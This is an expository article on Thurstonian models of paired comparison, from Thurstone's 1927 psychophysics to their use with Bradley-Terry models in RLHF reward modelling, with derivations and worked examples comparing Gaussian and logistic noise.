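# Thurstonian models of pairwise choice in preference learning

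## What the model says and where it comes from

A Thurstonian model is a statistical description of how people choose between two options when their choices are not perfectly repeatable. Suppose a person reads two explanations of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains the physics in four sentences, while answer B takes two and skips a step. She picks A, but when she sees the same two answers a week later, she picks B. She can do this without changing her mind about what makes a good explanation, because the two answers were close and struck her a little differently the second time.

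The model gives each option a fixed reward, a number representing the option's value to the judge (whoever makes the comparison). Each time the judge looks at an option, she perceives its reward plus random noise, and she picks the option with the larger perceived value. Suppose A has a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.5. If the noise adds 0.2 to A and subtracts 0.1 from B, she compares 1.2 with 0.4 and picks A. If a week later the rewards are the same but the noise subtracts 0.4 from A and adds 0.3 to B, she compares 0.6 with 0.8 and picks B.

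The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a bell curve on which small errors are common, large ones are rare, and errors up and down are equally likely. The standard deviation sets the width of the curve. About 68 per cent of draws fall within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95 per cent within two. If A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0.5, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 0.7, the judge perceives A as worth between 0.3 and 1.7 on roughly two looks out of three, and B as worth between -0.2 and 1.2. The ranges overlap, so B sometimes wins. The probability that A wins is the standard normal cumulative probability of the gap between the rewards divided by the standard deviation of the combined noise, which here is about 69 per cent.

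### Lifted weights

Louis Leon Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published the model in 1927 in several papers on psychophysics, the study of how perceived intensity depends on physical intensity. In a typical experiment, a person lifts two cylinders and reports which is heavier. Psychophysicists summarised the results with two older laws. Weber's law holds that the smallest increase a person can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 needs an increase of 100 grams to notice a change from 1,000. Fechner's law holds that perceived intensity grows with the logarithm of physical intensity. To build a scale of sensation, psychophysicists counted "just noticeable differences" and treated them as equal steps.

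No sharp threshold separates a noticeable difference from an unnoticeable one. A person who compares the same two weights again sometimes gives the opposite answer, so "noticeable" can only mean noticed on some share of trials, which experimenters often set at 75 per cent. Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* starts from this inconsistency. It uses the term "discriminal process" for whatever goes on in a person who reacts to a stimulus. Thurstone chose the term because it is noncommittal, and his argument holds whether the process is mental or physiological. The process varies from one occasion to the next. Its most common value determines the stimulus's position on the scale, and in preference learning this position is the reward. Its standard deviation, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is the option noise (σ).

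When location and spread are separate quantities, a choice share alone does not determine a distance. Thurstone showed this with an invented series of stimuli, each 10 per cent stronger than the one before. He let perceived intensity grow as the square of the physical magnitude, which breaks Fechner's law, and let the dispersion grow from 20 at the bottom of the series to about 52 at the top. Observers would then tell every neighbouring pair apart 75 per cent of the time, as Weber's law requires. But the perceived gap between neighbours grows from 21 units at the bottom to 44 at the top, so treating equal choice shares as equal distances would be wrong by a factor of about two. The two laws are equivalent, and a 75 per cent preference always represents the same difference, only when every stimulus has the same dispersion.

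Thurstone also used the distinction between scale values and dispersion to explain the effect of practice. He suggested that two lights look about as bright to an experienced laboratory subject as to a novice, but that the experienced subject ranks them correctly more often because practice reduces the dispersion without changing the scale values.

Thurstone gave two accounts of why the fluctuations should be normal, and they are somewhat in tension. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, he treated normality as a hypothesis to test by experiment, and reported that it had failed for certain stimuli while most came reasonably close. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he instead made it part of the definition of the scale, by spacing the stimuli so that the fluctuations are normal. Evidence can still count against the assumption under this definition, because a spacing that makes the fluctuations normal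 for one stimulus must also make them normal for all its neighbours, and nothing guarantees that it will.

### Handwriting, nationalities, crimes

This reasoning doesn't depend on physical weight. Thurstone called the model the law of comparative judgment, and it uses only choice shares. It therefore applies as readily to handwriting specimens as to cylinders, since the specimens have an order of excellence that people can judge, even though no instrument measures it.

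Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that the problem came out of his teaching. He grew tired of asking students which of two weights was heavier, so he asked instead which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. Their answers gave him a table of percentages, one for each pair, and he wanted a theory that could restore an erased entry. A regression would have filled the gap, but he thought it would not explain why people chose as they did. He worked on the question for months, "longer than I should admit".

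In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone gave 266 students all 171 pairs of nineteen crimes and had them underline the more serious crime in each. A psychophysicist knows the weights in advance and wants to find out how finely people discriminate between them, but Thurstone had to estimate both the positions of the crimes and the fineness of discrimination from the same table. From the fitted values he calculated that 83 per cent of the students should rate seduction as worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did. Predictions for other pairs were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. The scale measured seriousness as these students judged it, and Thurstone acknowledged that their ranking might be quite wrong by some objective standard. Any reward fitted to human choices likewise measures the judgments of the people who chose, which might also be wrong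 by such a standard.

Thurstone used sums and averages to turn the table into scale values. Frederick Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that this method gives a least-squares solution and provided a test of whether the fitted values reproduce the observed shares.

### Preference learning and reward models

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by scoring its answers with the reward model and training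 it towards answers that score well.

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training needs one because the optimisation step requires scores for far more answers than people could read, most of which did not exist when people made their judgements. Nor can anyone write the scoring rule by hand, since no formula captures what makes one reply to an anxious student better than another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the switch from numerical reward labels to comparisons as the central move in RLHF.

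Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, list several problems with asking people for scores directly. Different people mean different things by a 3. It is hard to say how bad an image must be to get a 1, and a judge who has already given a 10 cannot score a better image any higher. Often the scores are only needed to rank the options anyway. A comparison avoids these problems, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can agree that A beats B. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, so people can compare answers on tasks they could not do well themselves.

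Pairwise comparisons produce scores on an interval scale, like Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. A reward of 2 ranks an answer above one with a reward of 1, but doesn't show that the answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may well be wrong if the rejected one was worse. A choice alone also doesn't record how strongly the judge preferred the answer. Some developers ask judges to rate the strength of their preference on scales of up to eight points, but then reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

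Wins and losses can show how far apart items are because people's judgments are inconsistent. Thurstone argued that if 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart than B and C. If judges were perfectly consistent, every share would be 0 or 100 per cent, and the data would support only a ranking.

Lambert reports that most preference tuning for language models uses the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same structure as Thurstone's but a logistic curve in place of the normal one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise describes Bradley-Terry as the assumption behind most reward-based RLHF. Researchers use the Gaussian version when they want to model the noise in the comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* uses it to give each answer its own standard deviation as well as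 its own reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) applies it to image generators that remove noise from a picture in stages, and treats the comparison as less certain when the picture is noisier.

### Likelihood

The likelihood of a set of rewards is the probability that the model assigns to the observed choices, given those rewards. Maximum likelihood fits either model by choosing the rewards with the highest likelihood.

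Suppose A wins seven of ten independent comparisons with B. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50 per cent chance of winning each comparison, and the probability of this exact sequence of results is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. If the rewards give A a 70 per cent chance each time, the probability is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. At 90 per cent it drops to about 0.0005, because three losses are then unlikely. The probability is highest at 70 per cent, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.52s, where s (the difference noise) is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. This is the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward difference.

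These probabilities are tiny, and with thousands of comparisons they become too small for a computer to store, so software adds the logarithms of the individual choice probabilities instead. Training a reward model works the same way on a larger scale. It adjusts the weights of a network instead of a single difference, and the training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each observed choice.

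### What the noise stands for

So far we have treated the noise as variation in one person's perception, but the mathematics does not require that. The noise has at least three possible interpretations, all of which lead to the same formula.

Thurstone's original case is a single judge whose valuations vary from one judgment to the next. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he describes the ideal data for his law as several hundred judgments of every pair by one observer. The fitted reward is then that person's average valuation, and the noise is her inconsistency. If a generous mood raises her valuation of two handwriting specimens by the same amount, the comparison between them doesn't change.

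Few datasets record one person judging the same pair many times. Thurstone had 266 students who each judged a pair once, and RLHF datasets pool the choices of many annotators, the people who compare answers for a developer. The noise in such data may be disagreement between judges, since each judge might be perfectly consistent, with 70 per cent always choosing A and 30 per cent always choosing B. The fitted reward is then an average over the group, in units of how much the group disagrees, and it need not match any member's view. Thurstone called the step from one observer to many "a weak point in the argument". It requires opinions to follow a bell curve, which he thought was a safe assumption as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudice. Decades later he gave artichokes and oysters as cases where the assumption almost certainly fails, since people tend to either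 like or loathe them. His remedy was to assume normal errors only for one person's repeated judgments, and then to check whether the group's opinions were normal, skewed or had two peaks.

The remaining possibility is that the choices are not random and the analyst has left something out. A judge might always prefer the short answer when reading on her phone and the long one at her desk. If she makes 70 per cent of her comparisons at her desk and the dataset does not record the device, she looks like someone with a mild, inconsistent preference for long answers. The fitted reward is then the part of her valuation that the recorded facts can explain, and the noise is the rest. Recording the device would remove most of the noise. This interpretation is associated with what economists call random utility models, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes standard reward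 learning as maximum likelihood under a model of that family.

Choices in real preference data probably vary for several reasons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) includes two of them in its set-up. Each annotator has a private valuation of each answer and chooses with some noise around it, while the reward model has to fit a single function to all the annotators' pooled choices.

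The fitted model cannot show whether individual judges waver or hold steady preferences that differ from one another's. If answer A wins seven comparisons out of ten, the fitted reward difference is 0.52 whatever the cause. Asking the same judges again helps, because a wavering judge will sometimes switch and a steady one will not, though a judge who switches may be following an unrecorded rule. The distinction matters most when a developer optimises a language model against the fitted reward, which pushes it towards answers like A for everyone. If the judges were wavering, each gets the kind of answer she prefers on balance, but if they were divided, three in ten get a kind they would reject every time.

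## Deriving the choice probability from Gaussian noise

The formula for a choice takes a few lines of algebra and one fact about normal distributions. Call the two rewards rA and rB, and call the noise that the judge adds on a particular occasion εA and εB. The values she perceives are

vA = rA + εA and vB = rB + εB.

She picks A when vA is larger than vB, or in other words when the difference between them is positive. Subtracting gives

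vA − vB = (rA − rB) + (εA − εB).

The difference between the two perceived values is the sum of a fixed part, rA − rB, and a noise part that changes with each comparison. Each noise term has mean zero, so the difference has mean rA − rB.

The fact about normal distributions is that the difference between two normal variables is itself normal. This always holds when the two noises are independent. When they correlate, it holds if they are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normal too, and Mosteller's version of the model assumes this. Only the spread remains to be found. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of εA − εB is the average of (εA − εB)², which expands to εA² + εB² − 2εAεB. The first two terms average σA² and σB². The product εAεB averages ρσAσB, where ρ is the correlation between the two noises. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is positive when the judge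 tends to overrate both options at once. The difference noise s therefore satisfies

s² = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB.

The last step is to standardise. Subtracting rA − rB from the perceived difference and dividing by s leaves a standard normal variable, and A wins whenever that variable exceeds −(rA − rB)/s. The bell curve is symmetric, so the area to the right of −u equals the area to the left of u, and

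P(A over B) = Φ((rA − rB)/s).

The quantity inside Φ is the standardised margin, u. With rewards of 1 and 0.5 and independent noise of standard deviation 0.7 on each, s is √(0.49 + 0.49) = 0.99 and u is 0.5/0.99 = 0.505. This gives the 69 per cent quoted earlier for the two explanations of the blue sky.

Thurstone reached the uncorrelated version in *Psychophysical Analysis* by imagining a frequency table of the perceived differences over a long series of judgments. He assumed that the judge acts on any difference, however small. He doubted that this was exactly true of the smallest ones, but thought the error was probably minor. He also mostly used the formula in the other direction, to get from a choice share to a distance. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he wrote the law as

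S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2),

where S1 and S2 are the rewards, r is the correlation, and x12 is the value of u that corresponds to the observed share. A share of 76 per cent, for example, corresponds to 0.71.

The noise matters as much as the rewards. In each row below, A's reward exceeds B's by exactly 1.

| Noise on A | Noise on B | Correlation | s | u | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
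| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 1.90 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the larger noise causes nearly all of the drop in probability because the formula squares the noises before adding them. Removing the smaller noise would raise the probability by only half a percentage point.

### Thurstone's five cases

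*A Law of Comparative Judgment* simplifies the formula in stages. Case I applies the full formula to one observer who judges every pair many times. Each pair's observed share gives one equation, but if each pair had its own correlation, every new pair would also add an unknown, and there would never be enough equations. Thurstone therefore held the correlation constant across pairs. With one option's reward set to zero and its noise to one, five options give ten equations for nine unknowns (four rewards, four noises and the correlation). Four options give only six equations for seven unknowns.

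Case II applies the same formula to a group whose members each judge every pair once, so it requires the assumption that opinions within the group are normally distributed.

Case III sets the correlation to zero, so that s² = σA² + σB². Thurstone thought that the generous mood mentioned earlier would make the correlation positive, while contrast would make it negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. He thought contrast was strong for lifted weights and shades of grey but slight for complicated things like handwriting and children's drawings, and took zero as a safe value for those. He said this conjecture still needed experimental verification.

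Case III lets the noise level differ between items, so equal choice shares can correspond to unequal distances. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens where B beats A 71 per cent of the time and C beats B 71 per cent of the time, but the second gap is only two-thirds of the first. Noise with standard deviations of 9, 6 and 4 on A, B and C would produce this pattern, with gaps of about 6 and 4.

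Case IV made the calculation easier to do by hand. If two noises differ only a little, √(σA² + σB²) is close to 0.707(σA + σB), which makes the equation linear in the unknown noises. Thurstone preferred the difference to be between a tenth and a half of the first noise. With noises of 1 and 1.5, the approximation gives an s of 1.77, and the exact value is 1.80. With noises of 0.5 and 2, the approximation is still 1.77 but the exact value is 2.06, so the probability in the second row of the table comes out at 0.71 instead of 0.69. Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful version, but the approximation is unnecessary with a computer.

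Case V makes all the noise variances equal, so s² becomes 2σ². Thurstone recommended it for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal noise without an experimental test. It still became the standard version. Tsukida and Gupta describe it as the most popular simplification and call it "Thurstone's model", as does Cattelan's review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012). *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) uses the same name for Case III, which allows the noise variances to differ. Readers therefore have to check the denominator to know which case the name refers to.

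### Equal correlations

Zero correlation between every pair of options is hard to believe, and Mosteller showed that Case V still works if the correlations are equal but not zero. If all the noises have variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ) for every pair. Because the scale has no natural unit, the analyst can set s to 1 and fit the model exactly as with zero correlation. Mosteller could easily imagine attitude items with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but found it difficult to imagine them all uncorrelated. If σ is 1, these three correlations give values of s between 1.08 and 1.15, so treating them as equal introduces little error.

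When the correlation ρ is positive, the noise can be split into a part shared equally by every option, such as the effect of mood, and an independent part. The shared part cancels in the comparison, leaving independent noise with the smaller variance σ²(1 − ρ), so the model is again Case V.

Correlation changes the relative sizes of the measured reward gaps only when it differs between pairs. In the table, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 moved the probability from 0.76 to 0.94 because the rewards and noises were held fixed in known units, but an analyst has only the choices. If every pair had a correlation of 0.8, she would measure this gap as 1.58 units of s instead of 0.71, and every other gap would grow in the same proportion.

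### Options that share features

Noise correlations vary between pairs when some options have more in common than others. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. Drafts A and B are identical except that A ends by proposing a date for the repair, while draft C is a different email. The judge finds the tone of the paragraphs A and B share stiff one day and fine the next. This noise moves her valuations of A and B together, so it cancels when she compares them, leaving only the noise specific to each draft.

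Suppose the noise on each draft has a variance of 1, and the shared paragraphs account for 0.8 of it. The correlation between A and B is then 0.8, and s² is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks it 94 per cent of the time. With the same gap in reward between two unrelated emails, she would pick the better one only 76 per cent of the time. More generally, if a reward is a weighted sum of features and the noise is in the weights, s depends only on the features in which the two options differ.

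An analyst who assumes independent noises with standard deviation 1 will infer from a share of 94 per cent that the near-duplicates differ in reward by 1.58 × 1.41 = 2.24, more than twice the true difference. Now suppose C has the same reward as B. The judge picks A over B 94 per cent of the time, A over C 76 per cent of the time and B over C half the time. No Case V rewards fit all three shares, because B and C would need equal rewards to split evenly, and A would then have to beat both equally often. The shares violate a property that Cattelan calls strong stochastic transitivity, which holds in both Case V and the Bradley-Terry model. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two shares.

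All this assumes that the judge notices the difference between the answers. If two long answers differ by one word and she overlooks it, they are harder to tell apart than two unrelated answers, and correlation between the noise terms does not describe this mistake.

### Where √2 goes

Case V does not fix the unit of the scale, and there are two common ways to choose it. One sets the option noise σ to 1, so that s is √2 and the probability is Φ((rA − rB)/√2). The other sets s to 1, so that σ is about 0.71 and the probability is Φ(rA − rB).

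Tsukida and Gupta use s = 1 because it keeps the equations simple. They note that σ = 1 makes the scores easier to interpret, since a difference of 2 then means two standard deviations of one option's noise. Multiplying their scores by √2 converts them to the σ = 1 scale. Thurstone's equation for Case V, S1 − S2 = 1.4142x12, uses σ = 1. He contrasted this unit with the one in psychologist Edward Thorndike's handwriting scale, which was the standard deviation of the differences. An online transcription of Thurstone's paper gives Thorndike's unit as 0.707σ, but by Thurstone's equation it is 1.414σ.

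Either convention works if everyone keeps to it. But if someone fits rewards with σ = 1 and passes them to code that computes Φ(rA − rB), a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.76. A related mistake happens in simulations when a programmer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reward, generates choices, and fits them with s = 1. The fitted differences are then 0.71 times the true ones, which she may mistake for a bug in the optimiser. The predicted probabilities are still correct, so checking them won't reveal the mistake.

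*DT-PBO* (2025) is about finding a person's favourite option by asking her to compare candidates. It derives the choice probability Φ((rA − rB)/(√2σ)) from independent noises on the two options. It then sets σ to a chosen noise level times the median reward gap between random pairs, divided by √2, so the two factors of √2 cancel. At a noise level of 1, the higher-reward option in a pair with the median gap is chosen with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. Someone who took the noise level as the noise on each option would expect 0.76.

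*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) attaches the noise to the comparison rather than to each option, so its formula has no √2. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The Thurstonian version of its formula is Φ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards one answer relative to the other. β equals λ/s, where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point and s is the standard deviation of the comparison noise. For a fixed λ, a larger β therefore means less noise. Under Case V, the noise on each option is σ = λ/(√2β), so recovering it from β requires knowing λ.

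When a paper doesn't state its convention, you can usually infer it from a worked prediction. Cattelan fits the choices of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, and the probability that a student prefers London to Paris is Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = 0.66, so s is 1. With σ = 1, the same scores would give 0.62. If each undecided student counts as half a vote for each university, London's actual share was 66 per cent.

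### What Case V identifies

In Case V, even unlimited comparisons can't determine the zero of the scale or its unit. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, and therefore the choice probabilities too. As Cattelan points out, two studies with no option in common can't be put on one scale, because nothing fixes the distance between their zeros. Analysts usually set one option's reward to zero, such as Stockholm's in the Vienna example, or make the rewards sum to zero. Finding a meaningful zero requires a different kind of experiment or further assumptions.

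The unit of reward is arbitrary because only the ratio of reward difference to noise enters the formula. A reward difference of 1 with a noise standard deviation of 1 on each option gives a choice probability of 0.76, and so does a difference of 2 with standard deviations of 2. Doubling all the rewards and all the noise changes no probability, so the absolute noise level can't be determined from choices alone. If one judge picks A over B 76 per cent of the time and another does so 92 per cent of the time, the second might care twice as much about the difference or be half as noisy, and their choices can't distinguish these explanations.

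Choices don't show that the noises are equal and independent, either. Cattelan gives an example with three options. In the first version, the noises are independent with a variance of 1, so s² is 2 for every pair. In the second, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25. The covariance (the correlation times the two standard deviations) is 0.125 between the first and second options, 0.375 between the second and third, and zero between the first and third. For the first pair, s² is 0.75 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 2, and the other two pairs also come to 2. The same rewards produce the same probabilities in both versions, so no number of pairwise choices can distinguish them. A good Case V fit is therefore evidence that the difference noise is about the same for every pair, but it doesn't show how the noise divides between the options. Estimating a separate noise for each option requires an assumption about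 the correlations.

### Behaviour clips

People who train robots or game-playing agents often ask judges to watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows the usual method, in which the probability of a choice is a logistic function of the difference between the clips' scores, and fits a separate scoring function for each user. The Gaussian version replaces the logistic function with Φ. If a clip's score is the sum of the rewards of its steps, RA for clip A and RB for clip B, the probability of choosing A is Φ((RA − RB)/s).

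Using one value of s for every pair assumes that the judge forms a single impression of each clip, with the same error variance whether the clip lasts two seconds or twenty. She might instead make a separate error at each step. If these errors are independent and each has standard deviation τ, their variances add, so s² = (TA + TB)τ², where TA and TB are the numbers of steps in the two clips. When all clips have the same length, s is again the same for every pair, and the two formulas differ only in units.

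The two assumptions give different choice probabilities when clip lengths vary. Suppose agent A earns 0.1 more per step than agent B, and τ is 0.5. Over 25 steps the gap is 2.5 and s is 3.54, so judges choose A 76 per cent of the time. Over 100 steps the gap is 10 and s rises to 7.07, so they choose A 92 per cent of the time. If s had stayed at 3.54, as it does with one noise term per clip, they would choose A 99.8 per cent of the time. If the errors arise step by step, an analyst who uses a fixed s will find that judges choose less decisively between long clips than her model predicts, and more decisively between short ones.

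Errors at different steps are probably not independent. A judge who finds a robot's walk ugly today will find it ugly at every step. If she makes the same error throughout a clip, the clip's noise has a standard deviation of Tτ, which grows as fast as the gap, so in this example A wins 56 per cent of the time however long the clips are. Averaging the step rewards and adding one noise term with a standard deviation of τ to each clip gives the same prediction. Comparisons at several clip lengths would help to choose between these assumptions, because they all fit comparisons at a single length equally well.

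## Choosing between Gaussian and logistic noise

The Bradley-Terry model describes choice in the same way as Thurstone's model, but with Gumbel noise on each option instead of Gaussian noise. Gumbel noise falls below a value x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Its distribution has a longer upper tail than lower tail, so large overestimates are more common than large underestimates.

The choice probability takes two lines. Write a for exp(rA) and b for exp(rB). If the judge perceives A as worth v, and t stands for exp(−v), then B falls below v with probability exp(−bt). Averaging over the values that A might take, with t running from zero to infinity, gives

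P(A over B) = ∫ a exp(−at) exp(−bt) dt = a/(a + b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

This probability is the logistic function of the reward difference. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves the result by treating t as a waiting time. Suppose two phones ring at random, A's on average a times an hour and B's b times, and the judge picks whichever rings first. If A's phone rings three times as often as B's, it rings first 75 per cent of the time.

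A sum of many small independent influences is approximately Gaussian, while the largest of many independent influences is often approximately Gumbel. Gaussian noise is therefore the natural assumption if a judge's impression of an essay adds up her reactions to every sentence, and Gumbel noise is more natural if her impression depends on the one sentence that struck her most. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) includes the extreme-value argument among several derivations of the model, and credits Thompson and Singh with introducing extreme values to the subject in 1967.

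Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the noise to differences between annotators, each of whom is consistent but has a personal bias towards or against each answer. The Bradley-Terry model then requires the difference between two biases to follow a logistic distribution. With three answers, A, B and C, independent Gumbel biases make all three pairwise differences logistic. The A–C difference is the sum of the A–B and B–C differences, and it can be logistic even though a sum of independent logistic variables isn't, because B's bias enters both differences and makes them dependent.

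### How close the curves are

A link function turns a reward difference into a choice probability. The Gaussian and logistic links use different units, so comparing their shapes requires a conversion. The difference between two Gumbel noises has a standard deviation of 1.81. To match it, we can multiply the Gaussian link's input u by 1.81 before applying the logistic function, which leaves a gap of up to 0.023 between the curves. Multiplying by about 1.702 instead reduces the largest gap to its minimum, which is less than 0.01.

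| u | Gaussian | Logistic | Worse option wins (Gaussian) | Worse option wins (logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.701 | 1 in 3.2 | 1 in 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.968 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 31 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.9940 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 166 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 0.9989 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 906 |

Rewards from a Bradley-Terry fit are therefore about 1.7 times as large as rewards from a Gaussian fit to the same data with s = 1, if most choices are reasonably close. The conversion fails for lopsided pairs. A choice share of 99.9 per cent requires a reward difference of 3.1 in the Gaussian model and 6.9 in the logistic model, which is 4.1 after dividing by 1.702.

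The models also give different probabilities when the analyst adds up reward differences. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time and B beats C 90 per cent of the time. In the Gaussian model each reward difference is 1.28, so A beats C with probability Φ(2.56), or 99.5 per cent. In the logistic model the odds multiply, so A beats C with odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent.

If A beats B in 90 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 90 per cent, the Gaussian model predicts about five wins for C in 1,000 comparisons of A with C, and the logistic model predicts about twelve. If the 90 per cent shares were known exactly, an experimenter would need about 1,800 comparisons of A with C to keep the risk of choosing the wrong model to 5 per cent, whichever model is right. Because she also has to estimate those shares, she needs roughly 2,300 comparisons of each of the three pairs, or 7,000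 in all.

### Evidence from choices

Thurstone expected someone to test the shape of the noise distribution. In a passage that Yellott quotes, he suggested trying triangular and other distributions, and said that showing the Gaussian left the smallest errors might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. He was unlikely to think of the Gumbel distribution, which became prominent in statistics only a year later.

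R. Duncan Luce was the logistic model's main advocate in psychology. His 1959 choice axiom implies that each option has a strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the options on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with exp(r) as the strength. A table in Luce's own book shows that the model's predictions for pairs are almost identical to those of Case V.

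Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, reviewed experiments comparing the Gaussian and logistic models and reported that the two models fitted about equally well. Their predictions usually differed by less than one percentage point, so he estimated that telling them apart would take thousands of observations on each pair.

One of Bower's examples shows how hard it is to tell the two models apart with an ordinary experiment. The psychologist P. T. Young offered rats a choice between foods at the end of a T-shaped maze. They chose sugar over wheat 55 per cent of the time and wheat over casein 70 per cent of the time. From these shares, the logistic model predicts that they would choose sugar over casein 74.0 per cent of the time, and the Gaussian model predicts 74.2 per cent. The actual share was 73.8 per cent, which Bower presented as a success for the logistic rule.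 Telling the two predictions apart would take about 650,000 choices between sugar and casein, even if the other two shares were known exactly.

In Dawkins's threshold model, each option has a threshold, and a fluctuating level of excitement triggers the choice. The subject picks an option if the excitement passes only that option's threshold, and picks at random if it passes both. If A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time each, the model predicts that A beats C 98.0 per cent of the time. Dawkins collected a large amount of paired-comparison data in 1969 to support the model, but Yellott notes that the data fit Case V and the choice axiom very well too.

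With fits this close, Bower preferred the logistic rule because it was easier to work with and followed from a single assumption. He also proposed a mechanism for it, in which a rat in a maze looks down one alley and either walks in or looks again. If the rat is equally likely to look either way, and it approaches with probability 0.3 after each look at the black alley and 0.1 after each look at the white one, it ends up in the black alley 75 per cent of the time. These choice probabilities follow the logistic rule exactly, without assuming Gumbel noise. The mechanism correctly predicted how often two groups of 15 rats looked back and forth before choosing. This is good evidence about how rats look around in mazes, but it doesn't test how often they make very unlikely choices, which is where the Gaussian and logistic models differ.

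Bower also considered using outside knowledge to separate the models. Suppose hunger multiplies the strength of a rat's response to every food by the same factor. If choice depends on the difference in strength, hungrier rats should choose their preferred food more often, but if it depends on the ratio, hunger should not affect how often they choose it. The test relies on the assumption about hunger being correct, and Bower doubted that psychologists would soon have sufficiently confirmed laws of that kind.

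Burke and Zinnes compared the Gaussian and logistic models in *A paired comparison of pair comparisons* (1965). Yellott cites them for the standard definition of equivalence: two theories are equivalent for a type of experiment if no possible result could reject one in favour of the other. The two models are not equivalent by this definition, because they make different predictions about the chain. Whether anyone could detect the difference in practice is a separate question, closer to the one in the title of Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992).

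Stern also proposed a family of models that connects the two, and Cattelan includes it in her review. In terms of the phones, the judge picks the option whose phone is first to ring k times. With k = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, and as k grows it approaches Case V. With k = 2 it predicts that the judge picks A over C in the chain 99.1 per cent of the time, between the logistic model's 98.8 and the Gaussian model's 99.5. An analyst could estimate k from data, but would need as many lopsided comparisons as before.

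Some evidence favours the logistic curve. Sun and colleagues say it became standard partly for convenience and partly because it fitted better, citing Elo's and Glickman's work on rating players. But upsets between players needn't have the same distribution as annotators' surprising choices between two answers.

Researchers can also avoid choosing a curve. Davison and Wood, in *Fitting Unidimensional Choice Models with Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, estimate scale values for a class of models that includes Case V and Bradley-Terry. Their method suits a small set of options with a reliable choice share for every pair. It is less useful for reward modelling, where most pairs of answers have one judgment or none.

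### Three or more options

Yellott showed that Gumbel noise isn't the only independent noise whose differences are logistic, so even a perfect Bradley-Terry fit wouldn't show that the noise is Gumbel. The formula for the known alternative fills at least a page, and he thought nobody would want to base a theory of choice on it. But if Case V held exactly for every pair, and the noises were independent with the same distribution, they would have to be Gaussian. This follows from Cramér's 1936 proof that the difference between two independent noises can be Gaussian only if both noises are.

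The ambiguity disappears when people choose from three options as well as from pairs. Yellott proved that Gumbel noise is then the only independent, identically distributed noise that satisfies Luce's choice axiom. He conjectured that choices among three options would always determine the type of noise. He later found a counterexample with two unusual distributions, but his proof still covers the Gaussian and the Gumbel.

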